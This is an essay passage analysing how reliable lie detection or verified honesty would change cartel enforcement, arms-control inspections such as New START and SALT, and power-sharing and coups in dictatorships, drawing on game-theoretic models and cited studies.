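Once an authority has chosen a market to investigate, it has an easier task than a firm that suspects a rival of cheating on a cartel. A firm can confine a plan to cheat to a few of its own managers, but somebody in every member firm has to know about an explicit cartel. Suppose four firms each have 30 managers, three of whom know about the cartel. If the authority uses a perfect lie detector to question five random managers in every firm, it has a 90% chance of finding at least one who knows, compared with 43% if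 it questions five in a single firm.

The law makes direct questioning difficult. The American protection against self-incrimination covers people but not companies, which courts can force to produce records. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission can require a company to provide documents and answer factual questions, but cannot make it admit that it broke competition law. A company can therefore decline to answer the question "Are you in a cartel?" American prosecutors can compel a witness to testify by granting immunity, but then can't use the testimony against that witness.

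Courts are also wary of lie detectors. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, partly because experts disagreed about its reliability. A much better detector would weaken that argument. But four justices also objected that such evidence could interfere with the jury's role in judging who is telling the truth, and greater accuracy might make that problem worse.

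An authority could still invite managers to take a test voluntarily. Innocent firms would have a reason to accept if it spared them an investigation. American jurors are not allowed to treat a criminal defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, but investigators could use refusals to decide which firms to pursue. A right to refuse would then be less valuable in practice.

### When nobody has anything to confess

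A company can prepare for questions by keeping its managers ignorant. For example, it might hire a consultant to recommend prices and never ask whether competitors use the same one. Its managers could then truthfully deny knowing of any agreement. The authority would need to ask how the company chose its prices and then question the consultant, which is closer to an ordinary investigation than to asking a single decisive question.

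Tacit collusion is even harder to expose this way. A manager asked about an agreement can honestly say there isn't one. The authority could instead ask whether the manager kept prices high because rivals would retaliate, but in most places a manager who honestly said yes would not be admitting to an offence.

Better detection of explicit cartels may therefore push some firms towards tacit collusion, as Bourveau and colleagues inferred from American companies' disclosures. There is a hint of this in the laboratory experiment on leniency, where players outside cartels charged an average of 3.5 when talking was legal, but 4.2 under fines and 4.1 under leniency. When talking is risky, refusing to talk no longer suggests that a player intends to compete.

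### Searching data for cartels

Authorities have reason to look for methods that do not depend on confessions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) reports that leniency applications in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Worldwide, they were already down 42% in 2019, before the pandemic. In a 2017 survey, authorities in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand said that leniency led to about half of the cartel cases they detected, compared with 80% in the European Union.

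The decline could mean there are fewer cartels, but Lapenta cites studies suggesting that the share that goes undetected has remained high and fairly stable. Other possible reasons include the risk that customers will sue a firm that confesses and the cost of applying for leniency in several countries. Authorities may also have relied so heavily on confessions that they stopped looking for cartels themselves, which gave members less reason to confess. In the two-firm example with a δ of 0.7, cutting the chance that the authority discovers the cartel from 10% to 5% raises the value of membership from 108 to 134, while a cheat who confesses still gets only 100.

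Many authorities now use software to screen markets for signs of collusion. *Computational Antitrust*, a review of reports from 25 competition agencies, found that bid-rigging was the most common target. Spain's system, BRAVA, learns from past cases and maps links between companies, bids and individuals. Some tools measure the spread of bids and the gaps between them. The Obara Residences auction in Kumatori would probably have stood out, because the winning bid was far below four closely bunched losing bids. The ring had hidden the winning bid to stop its members from cheating, which left a pattern that an outsider could detect.

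Payments between cartel members can also leave traces. *Whose bias is it* (De Cooman, 2022) describes a pattern in which one firm sells more than its usual share while another sells less, and then they reverse. The citric acid producers made members that exceeded their quotas buy from other members, which could have produced a similar pattern.

A screen can greatly narrow the search for cartels by identifying markets to investigate, but investigators still have to prove that the firms colluded. If cartels are rare, most of the markets it flags may have no cartel, just as the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph flagged far more innocent employees than spies.

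AI can also speed up the investigation that follows. Lithuania's competition authority tested a system that looks for unusual communication patterns in documents. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field*, the search for evidence took one week instead of the usual several months, although the overall results were mixed. Greece has a tool that searches seized files for emails sent directly between competitors.

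These methods work best where data is plentiful. Governments keep records of bids for public contracts, but private buyers seldom publish theirs. *Computational Antitrust* warns that agencies may come to favour the offences their software can find over equally harmful ones. Chile's authority has widened its monitoring by tracking the prices of more than 80,000 products, though high or similar prices can have many innocent causes.

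Pricing software also complicates verification. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is screening for algorithmic collusion, and the European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026). The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) tells businesses to understand the technology that informs their decisions, which would make deliberate ignorance a weaker excuse. But if two pricing programs have learned to avoid price wars without being told to, a search of the companies' emails may find nothing, and even an honest manager may be unable to explain why prices are high.

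## Arms control: what verified honesty would settle between states, and what inspections expose

No authority above states can search their offices or reward informers, so they have to check one another. Unlike cartel agreements, treaties are lawful and usually public, so proof of compliance doesn't incriminate anyone. But the state that receives the proof may be preparing for war, and what it learns while checking could help it win.

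### Two causes of avoidable wars

War is costly, so both sides should gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly what a war would decide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't always do so. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each side $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than $30.

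Fearon finds two main reasons why states may fail to reach such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may be unable to commit to the bargain, even if they know everything about each other.

Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided. States can pay each other or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible issues are really due to commitment problems.

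### What a lie detector could settle

If each state in the example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Something similar happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

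States can also misjudge how much a rival minds fighting. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B $20 (a strong B) or $40 (a weak B). A strong B would fight if offered less than $30, while a weak B would settle for $10. If A offers $30, it keeps $70 for certain. If it offers $10, it keeps $90 when B is weak, but when B is strong it gets a war that is worth $30 to A. The low offer is the better gamble if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be weak.

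A can't find out by asking B, because a weak B would also claim to be strong. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military action. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

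A reliable lie detector would prevent this kind of war. A could ask whether B would fight if offered only $10, then make an offer that B would accept. B's answer would remain true after the test, because a strong B does better by fighting than by accepting $10. A cartel member's promise to keep its price high is different, because the member could gain by breaking it.

### A sincere rival that is growing stronger

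Now suppose the two states dispute an income of $100 a year. With a yearly δ of 0.9, all the payments are worth $1,000 today. A war costs each side $100, and the winner takes the whole income permanently. The states are equally strong this year, but A is growing, and from next year it would have an 80% chance of winning.

If B fights now, it can expect half of $1,000 minus the cost, or $400. If it waits, fighting will be worth only $100 to it next year, so A can then demand terms that leave B no more than that. Even if A gives B all of this year's $100 income, peace is worth only $190 to B. B therefore attacks, although splitting the income equally every year would be worth $500 to each of them.

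This war can happen without secrets or misunderstandings. As Fearon points out, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a future attack. A's leaders could sincerely promise to keep splitting the income equally and pass a perfect lie detector. But next year they, or their successors, could demand more, and B would no longer be strong enough to refuse. Preventive war therefore remains possible even when intentions are verified.

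A rising state could limit the sources of its new strength. This is hard if the strength comes from economic growth, but easier if it comes from building weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. In the paper's model, peace prevails when rivals can see this investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from making it. When states can arm in secret, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence that they are arming. Verifying what a state is doing can therefore prevent some wars that verifying its intentions can't.

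Surprise attacks create a similar problem. Suppose whoever strikes first in the one-off $100 dispute has a 75% chance of winning. Attacking is then worth $55 to either state, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate later. Fearon doubts that many wars have started for this reason alone, but the advantage of striking first makes other disputes harder to settle.

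### Keeping rivals guessing

A state may not want a test that would make war less likely. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50% chance that state B is weak. To avoid risking war, A offers $30, which a weak B accepts. With a lie detector, A would discover the weakness and offer only $10. In this case the detector doesn't prevent a war, and it costs B $20.

States may even create uncertainty deliberately. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that begin with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other unsure exactly how strong it has become, although this uncertainty creates a risk of war. The result may help explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy.

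Strong states can have reasons for secrecy too. In 1904 Japan knew from its superior intelligence service where Russian forces in the region were weak. Explaining this to the Russians might have persuaded them to compromise, but it would also have shown them what to fix. With a lie detector, Japan could have proved that it believed it had an even chance of winning, without saying why. Russia might still have thought that the Japanese were honestly mistaken.

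### A deal without inspections

Arms control agreements mostly concern conduct, such as whether a state is building missiles. Coe and Vaynman model a deal between state B, which might arm, and state A, which wants to stop it. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.

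If B accepts, it can try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone immediately knows that B is armed. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. There are no false alarms.

Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. A either tolerates this or starts a costly conflict. Under a deal, B stays unarmed, and A makes it a better offer in return. Let S, the surplus, be the total amount that the two states save. Let G be how much better off B would be if it succeeded in arming than if the deal collapsed. A deal without inspections can hold if

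δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since A will withdraw its reward if it catches B or if B succeeds in arming. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost of the attempt.

If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 4, the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ and the right side is 0.26, so satellites and spies must detect at least 21% of failed attempts. If B kept trying, it would still have about a 35% chance of arming before A caught it. The deal still holds because B would risk losing its reward and would have to pay for each attempt.

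The required detection rate depends heavily on how fast B can arm. If λ doubles to 0.2, the required rate rises from 21% to 61%. If arming is less valuable (G = 3), the required rate falls to about 10%. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring in a country with advanced nuclear technology. A limit of 100 weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

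### What inspectors learn

Suppose satellites and spies can detect only 10% of B's attempts to arm, so B would have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection would always make a deal possible if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

A's new knowledge makes conflict more attractive to it, so A needs a larger share of the surplus to keep to the deal. That leaves less to reward B, so the detection rate has to be higher to deter B from cheating.

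A deal also becomes impossible if A can learn too much from the inspections. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm before A had time to react. With the numbers above, this would be worth about 0.29 more to B than having no deal, so B must receive at least that much of the surplus, which leaves at most 0.71 for A. If the secrets are worth more than this to A in a conflict, A will exploit them instead of keeping to the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections.

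| Advantage that inspections give A in a conflict | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 28% |
| 0.8 | No rate is high enough |

The table assumes that A gains exactly what B loses. Coe and Vaynman call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. It is severe when inspectors can't reach the necessary detection rate without learning a lot else about the state. This is more likely when the state can easily hide banned weapons or keeps them near its other secrets.

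Exposure can also tempt cartel members to cheat, but a firm that loses customers to a cheater can retaliate with a price war. A government that loses a war may be unable to retaliate, so patience is much less useful to it.

A cartel can also hire an auditor, and its main worry is that investigators will find the records. States could use a neutral inspector who reported only whether they had complied, and Coe and Vaynman agree that this would avoid the trade-off in principle. But each state would have to be sure that the inspector would report violations and wasn't secretly working for the other side.

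### Iraq's palaces

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, believing that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that the trade-off between transparency and security prevented Iraq from proving this.

American intelligence agencies had good reason to distrust what they could see from outside. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and investigators discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Convincing the United States would have required very intrusive inspections.

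But the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved places like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested Saddam might be protecting his regime.

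A lie detector might not have prevented the war either. Saddam could truthfully have said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and admitting that would have confirmed what the Americans feared.

Coe and Vaynman's account has two weak points. Its evidence that sufficient inspections were possible is that an American-led team established the truth at modest cost after the invasion, when Saddam's government had already fallen. It also assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power if it had been satisfied about his weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had them.

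### Battleships and empty cupboards

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one.

Armies and air forces were harder to check. Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to be inspected because it feared revealing that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The great powers reached no agreement on land or air forces.

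Britain's position shows that a state may need to hide its weakness from friends as well as enemies. Britain also resembles the weak state in the $100 example, which does best when nobody can tell how strong it is.

### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union usually rejected inspections as spying. But it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they didn't threaten its other military secrets, so it didn't oppose them on principle.

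By early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, rather than scientific calculations. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

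The next year, the two sides failed to agree on a freeze in the number of missiles, but in 1972 they signed SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to spy satellites, which allowed each side to check the other without inspections. The satellites could reliably detect launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

Satellites couldn't adequately monitor medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which were smaller and could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Negotiators later found a narrower method for the Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which looked similar but was still legal. A sensor could check whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the technical details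 of the legal ones. In 1987 the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based medium-range missiles.

### How much the cases show

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. Safe inspections would not necessarily have saved that much money, because rivals would still have spent heavily on weapons that no treaty covered, and some had other reasons to refuse a deal. In 1964, for example, the Soviet Union had fewer strategic weapons than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind.

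Negotiators' public positions are also unreliable evidence of whether their governments needed inspections. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

In the INF talks, Soviet political leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The military secrets may have been as valuable as before. If the severity of a trade-off depends on what leaders believe, researchers could explain any refusal by calling the trade-off severe and any agreement by calling it mild. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by using documents that record what officials feared at the time.

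Older studies often attributed the failure of arms control to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how much monitoring was necessary. If inspections had been harmless, governments could have accepted enough of them to satisfy the hawks. This argument is persuasive when applied to hawks who sincerely feared cheating, but not to those who opposed any treaty. Daley notes that opponents of a test ban could treat any remaining uncertainty as a reason to reject it.

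### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe question whether better satellites were the main reason for SALT I. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger, different rockets into space, so analysts could easily tell them apart. In Coe and Vaynman's model, either better satellites or this separation would raise the detection rate without inspections, so the dispute is mainly about which of them raised it.

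Almost all military technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features affect how easily states can control it. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much monitoring is needed. The other is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn. They compared 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

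| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties, some without inspections | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no treaties |

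Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspections can show which it is doing. But the plant has little connection with a country's tanks or aircraft, so inspectors learn little about those forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants. They did not mention any danger to their armed forces, and they saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union.

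Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to belong there. Anti-satellite weapons are a good example. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian. Inspections might have settled such questions, but by then both countries relied on satellites for many military tasks. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors would see could create an unacceptable risk.

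The pattern is clear, but only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. One of the five, biotechnology, has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no standing system of inspections. States can therefore sign an agreement in the dead zone but may not be able to check that others are keeping it.

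### Watching from space

Satellites let a state check its rival without asking permission. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), satellites gave both superpowers unprecedented amounts of information and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

Reconnaissance satellites may also have prevented some wars. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared their spread with disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Early and Gartzke write for the Lowy Institute that satellites make surprise attacks harder and seem to have contributed to peace. In the $100 example, a warning that reduced the attacker's chance of winning from 75% to below 70% would make a peaceful split possible again.

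The evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of satellites from other advantages. Countries that can afford them tend to be powerful, which also discourages attacks. Satellites also can't settle the underlying dispute. Early and Gartzke observed in Good Authority that Russia could not invade a larger part of Ukraine covertly. Satellite images showed Russian troops gathering before February 2022, but Russia invaded that month anyway.

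Satellites leave some of the trade-off in place, because they also photograph things no treaty covers. Daley warns that better monitoring can still improve spying, since future methods may extract more from data a state has already shared.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The two countries regularly exchanged data about their forces. Each could also inspect the other's declared sites up to 18 times a year, as the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* explains.

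These inspections show that rivals can accept a lot of exposure under some conditions. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said both countries had been used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the rules even allowed inspectors to bring two rolls of adhesive tape. This willingness to be inspected fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because long-range missiles have few uses and inspecting them reveals little about other forces.

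The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2023 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, formally halted access. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Such a breach is harder to confirm or rule out without inspections, because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

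In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea but later declined it and called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). When the treaty expired, RFE/RL reported that Russia and the United States, which own about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, no longer had any binding limits, inspections or verification.

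Better verification might not have saved the treaty. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the leading powers weren't seriously open to a deal. They had experienced nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the dangers feel urgent, and each feared that looking too eager would encourage its rivals to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. A lie detector could make this problem worse by revealing which government wanted the agreement most.

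Including China would also make the trade-off harder to manage. Weisiger notes that combining monitoring with security is more difficult when nuclear forces are small. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so it could lose more if inspectors learned where they were.

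## Rulers, elites and coups: who gains when loyalty can be checked

Governments that sign treaties also depend on agreements among their own members. A dictator and his allies resemble a cartel, because they limit competition for power and divide the proceeds at the expense of ordinary citizens. The dictator can cheat by keeping more than his agreed share, and his allies can cheat by plotting a coup.

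### A coup as a bet on other people

In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, summarises an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever they expect to win. Coup organisers therefore try to look as if they have already won. They may seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or gather the senior officers and declare that everyone present has agreed, which nobody dares to dispute. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could defeat a majority that prefers the old ruler if those in the majority don't know how many others feel the same way.

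Suppose an army has ten commanders, and a coup succeeds if six of them join. How each commander fares depends on what he does and on whether the coup succeeds.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Joins** | 100 | −200 |
| **Stays loyal** | 0 | 40 |

If p is the chance of success, joining pays when

100p − 200(1 − p) ≥ 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be at least 0.71. If every commander expects the others to join, they all do. If every commander expects the others to stay loyal, nobody moves, even if all ten hate the ruler.

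An organiser who wants to change these expectations has to approach people, and any of them could inform the ruler. Suppose the organiser needs five recruits, and each commander has a 10% chance of being a loyalist who would expose the plot. The organiser then has a 59% chance of approaching no loyalists. A recruit who isn't a loyalist has to worry only about the other four, so for him the chance is 66%. Both figures are below the 71% needed, so the coup doesn't happen, even though nine in ten commanders would like it to.

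### Tests among plotters and tests by the ruler

Now suppose the organiser chooses whom to approach by running a lie detector on recordings of commanders' speeches and conversations. If it is as accurate as the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph, it flags 80% of loyalists and 16% of everyone else. Only about 2.6% of the commanders who pass are loyalists. The organiser's chance of avoiding an informer rises to 88%, and a recruit who knows about the screening puts the chance that none of the other four is a loyalist at 90%, so the coup goes ahead.

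A detector that requires a formal test would help the organiser less, because asking a commander to take it could reveal the plot. The test could still reassure people who had already made contact. Once enough commanders sincerely intend to join, none gains by changing his mind, since a commander who stays at home during a successful coup gets nothing. A commander would gain by informing, however, if the ruler paid informers more than 100, much as rewards can undermine a cartel member's promise to keep quiet.

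The ruler has an easier task, because exposing one plotter may be enough to expose them all. If a loyalty test detected only one plotter in five and the results were independent, six plotters would have a 26% chance of all passing one round of tests and a 7% chance of all passing two. A detector far too weak to sustain the two-firm cartel could therefore protect a dictator.

False alarms limit how harshly the ruler can punish commanders who fail such a test. If it flagged 16% of loyal commanders and the ruler punished them all as plotters, loyalty would be worth less than 2 on average instead of 40. Even loyal commanders would then have a reason to want a new ruler.

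According to *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026), dictators sometimes appoint less competent people because those people have few opportunities elsewhere and so stay loyal. With accurate tests of intentions, a ruler could also hire capable people. But a security chief who controlled the tests could clear fellow plotters and accuse rivals.

### When allies can check the ruler

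Allies also need information about the ruler. In Boix and Svolik's model, only the ruler sees how much the government has to share each year. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good year, in which the ruler receives 100 and owes the allies 40. In a bad year there is nothing to share. Allies who receive nothing can't tell whether the year was bad or the ruler kept their money. If they never rebelled after receiving nothing, the ruler could claim that every year was bad, so they sometimes rebel, even when the ruler was honest. Cartels in Green and Porter's model start price wars in weak markets for the same reason.

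Let s be the chance that the allies overthrow a ruler who doesn't pay them, and V the value to an honest ruler of staying in power. A ruler who withholds the allies' share gains 40 now and loses V, from next year on, with probability s. Honesty therefore pays if

δsV ≥ 40

An honest ruler keeps 60 in a good year, or 36 a year on average. If the allies can see the accounts, they never rebel by mistake, and V is 36/(1 − δ). If they can't, they may overthrow an honest ruler in the 40% of years that are bad, which reduces V to 36/(1 − δ(1 − 0.4s)). The ruler will share honestly if δ is at least 40/(40 + 36s) when the allies can see the accounts, and 40/(40 + 20s) when they can't.

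| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (s) | Lowest δ, allies see the accounts | Lowest δ, allies do not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The ruler also benefits from this scrutiny. If δ is 0.85 and a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, being in power is worth 240 to an honest ruler whose allies can see the accounts, but 113 if they can't. Boix and Svolik argue that this is why many dictators accept councils, parties and legislatures with regular meetings and rules. These bodies let allies review spending and policy, and make it obvious when the ruler is avoiding them.

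Scrutiny of the ruler helps sustain power-sharing only while the allies could plausibly remove the ruler. With a δ of 0.85, power-sharing survives in the first row of the table with or without open accounts, survives in the second row only if accounts are open, and fails in the third row either way. Loyalty tests that catch rebels early would reduce s and move a regime down the table. Unlike checks on the ruler, which help a coalition share power, checks on the allies therefore make it easier for the ruler to stop sharing it.

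### The Politburo and Mexico's presidents

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's main decision-making body, shows how much formal rules depend on the power of the ruler's allies. Until the purges of 1936–38 it generally followed its rules on membership, agendas and decisions. By then Stalin was strong enough to rule alone. The formal rules hardly changed, but he made the important decisions with a small group he selected himself, often at informal late-night meetings without records.

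When Stalin's health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his colleagues began meeting without him, 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952. They set up committees with clear rules, which became a basis for collective leadership after his death. In 1957 this system made Khrushchev's growing independence visible enough to alarm his colleagues. Several feared he was about to eliminate them and tried to remove him, but failed.

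Mexico had over 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, about one every nine months. After leading politicians founded the National Revolutionary Party in 1929, the country settled into a long period of authoritarian rule in which presidents peacefully replaced one another every six years. The party managed the competition that had led to violence.

In a statistical comparison of dictatorships, Boix and Svolik found that leaders who ruled through institutions tended to last longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. The second result fits their explanation, since allies who can see the accounts are less likely to mistake a recession for theft. But the institutions may not have caused all of the extra stability. Secure rulers may be more willing to create a legislature, and Mexico changed in many other ways after 1929.

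### Discontent that nobody can see

Citizens, like commanders, may not know how many others want the ruler gone. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how this can make a revolution surprise even its leaders. In the model, people weigh the discomfort of hiding their real opinion against the rewards and punishments for expressing it. Supporting the opposition becomes more attractive as its public following grows, so each person switches sides once it reaches a certain size. Those who dislike the government most switch first.

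Suppose one of ten citizens will protest alone. Two others will join once they see two protesters, and the remaining seven each have a different threshold, from three protesters up to nine. The first person protests and nobody follows. Now suppose bread prices rise, and this makes one of the people who needed to see two protesters willing to join after seeing one. There are then two protesters, which brings in a third, then a fourth, until a slight change in one person's attitude has brought all ten into the street.

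Kuran applies this to France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder but "nothing serious". In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted the Shah's fall but privately told associates in early 1978 that the Shah would probably stay in power.

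These cases show that outsiders and rulers can badly misjudge a regime's support. They are weaker evidence for Kuran's explanation, because he chose revolutions that had surprised people and nobody can measure hidden opinions in advance. A government's own mistakes during a crisis could also cause a sudden collapse.

If Kuran is right, the effect of reading people's opinions depends on who sees the results. In the example, a ruler who alone could see them would need to arrest or buy off only the one person whose attitude had changed. But if everyone could see a trustworthy count of private opinions, all ten might protest at once, even without the rise in bread prices.

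### The case against mind-reading

Conduit, a company in San Francisco, is collecting data from people as they talk to an AI system, in the hope of developing what it calls telepathy. Keller, in *Don't Build Mindreading*, urges people not to work on such technology, fund it or supply data for it. The argument has five main premises:

1. A dictatorship can suppress only so many rebels at once, so its greatest danger is that many people will discover they agree and rise up together.
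2. Mind-reading would let the ruler find people when they first begin to have doubts.
3. Friends who enjoy working together gain little from detecting disloyalty, while a criminal who fears informers gains a lot, and dictators gain the most.
4. A company that develops the technology can't keep it to itself, because its staff, data and suppliers help others to catch up.
5. Progress depends on what people choose to work on, so they can delay a harmful technology.

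Keller also points out that decency under a brutal government often requires lying. Oskar Schindler saved over 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by deceiving and bribing officials, which he could not have done if they had been able to read his mind.

The first two premises fit Kuran's model, but a ruler may not need to monitor the public at all. Decker, in *No We Should Not Develop Telepathy*, argues that protests bring down governments only when the security forces are unwilling to shoot. Dictators now protect themselves from their own forces by having everyone watch everyone else, so no single group can take over. Decker expects reliable loyalty tests to make this unnecessary.

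Keller's claim about who gains most is less secure, because it compares dictators with friends and leaves out people who want to cooperate but don't trust each other. Two states that could prove their resolve might avoid a war, which is worth a great deal to both. The value of detecting disloyalty depends on how much damage the disloyalty could do, which can be large among willing partners too. Keller's claim about coercion is more secure, since a dictator can force people to take a test and punish them for the result.

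The last two premises are in tension. If the technology spreads easily, democracies can't keep it from dictators. But dictators who want it badly enough may develop it themselves, in which case restraint by American companies would delay them only for a limited time. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* considers this likely if lie detection proves useful to them.

### Replies, and who can refuse a test

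Some readers of Keller's essay replied that the technology could make powerful people more honest, since voters could demand that candidates prove their good intentions and investigators could expose corruption. Others thought it would add little to modern dictatorships, which can already stop their opponents from communicating and organising.

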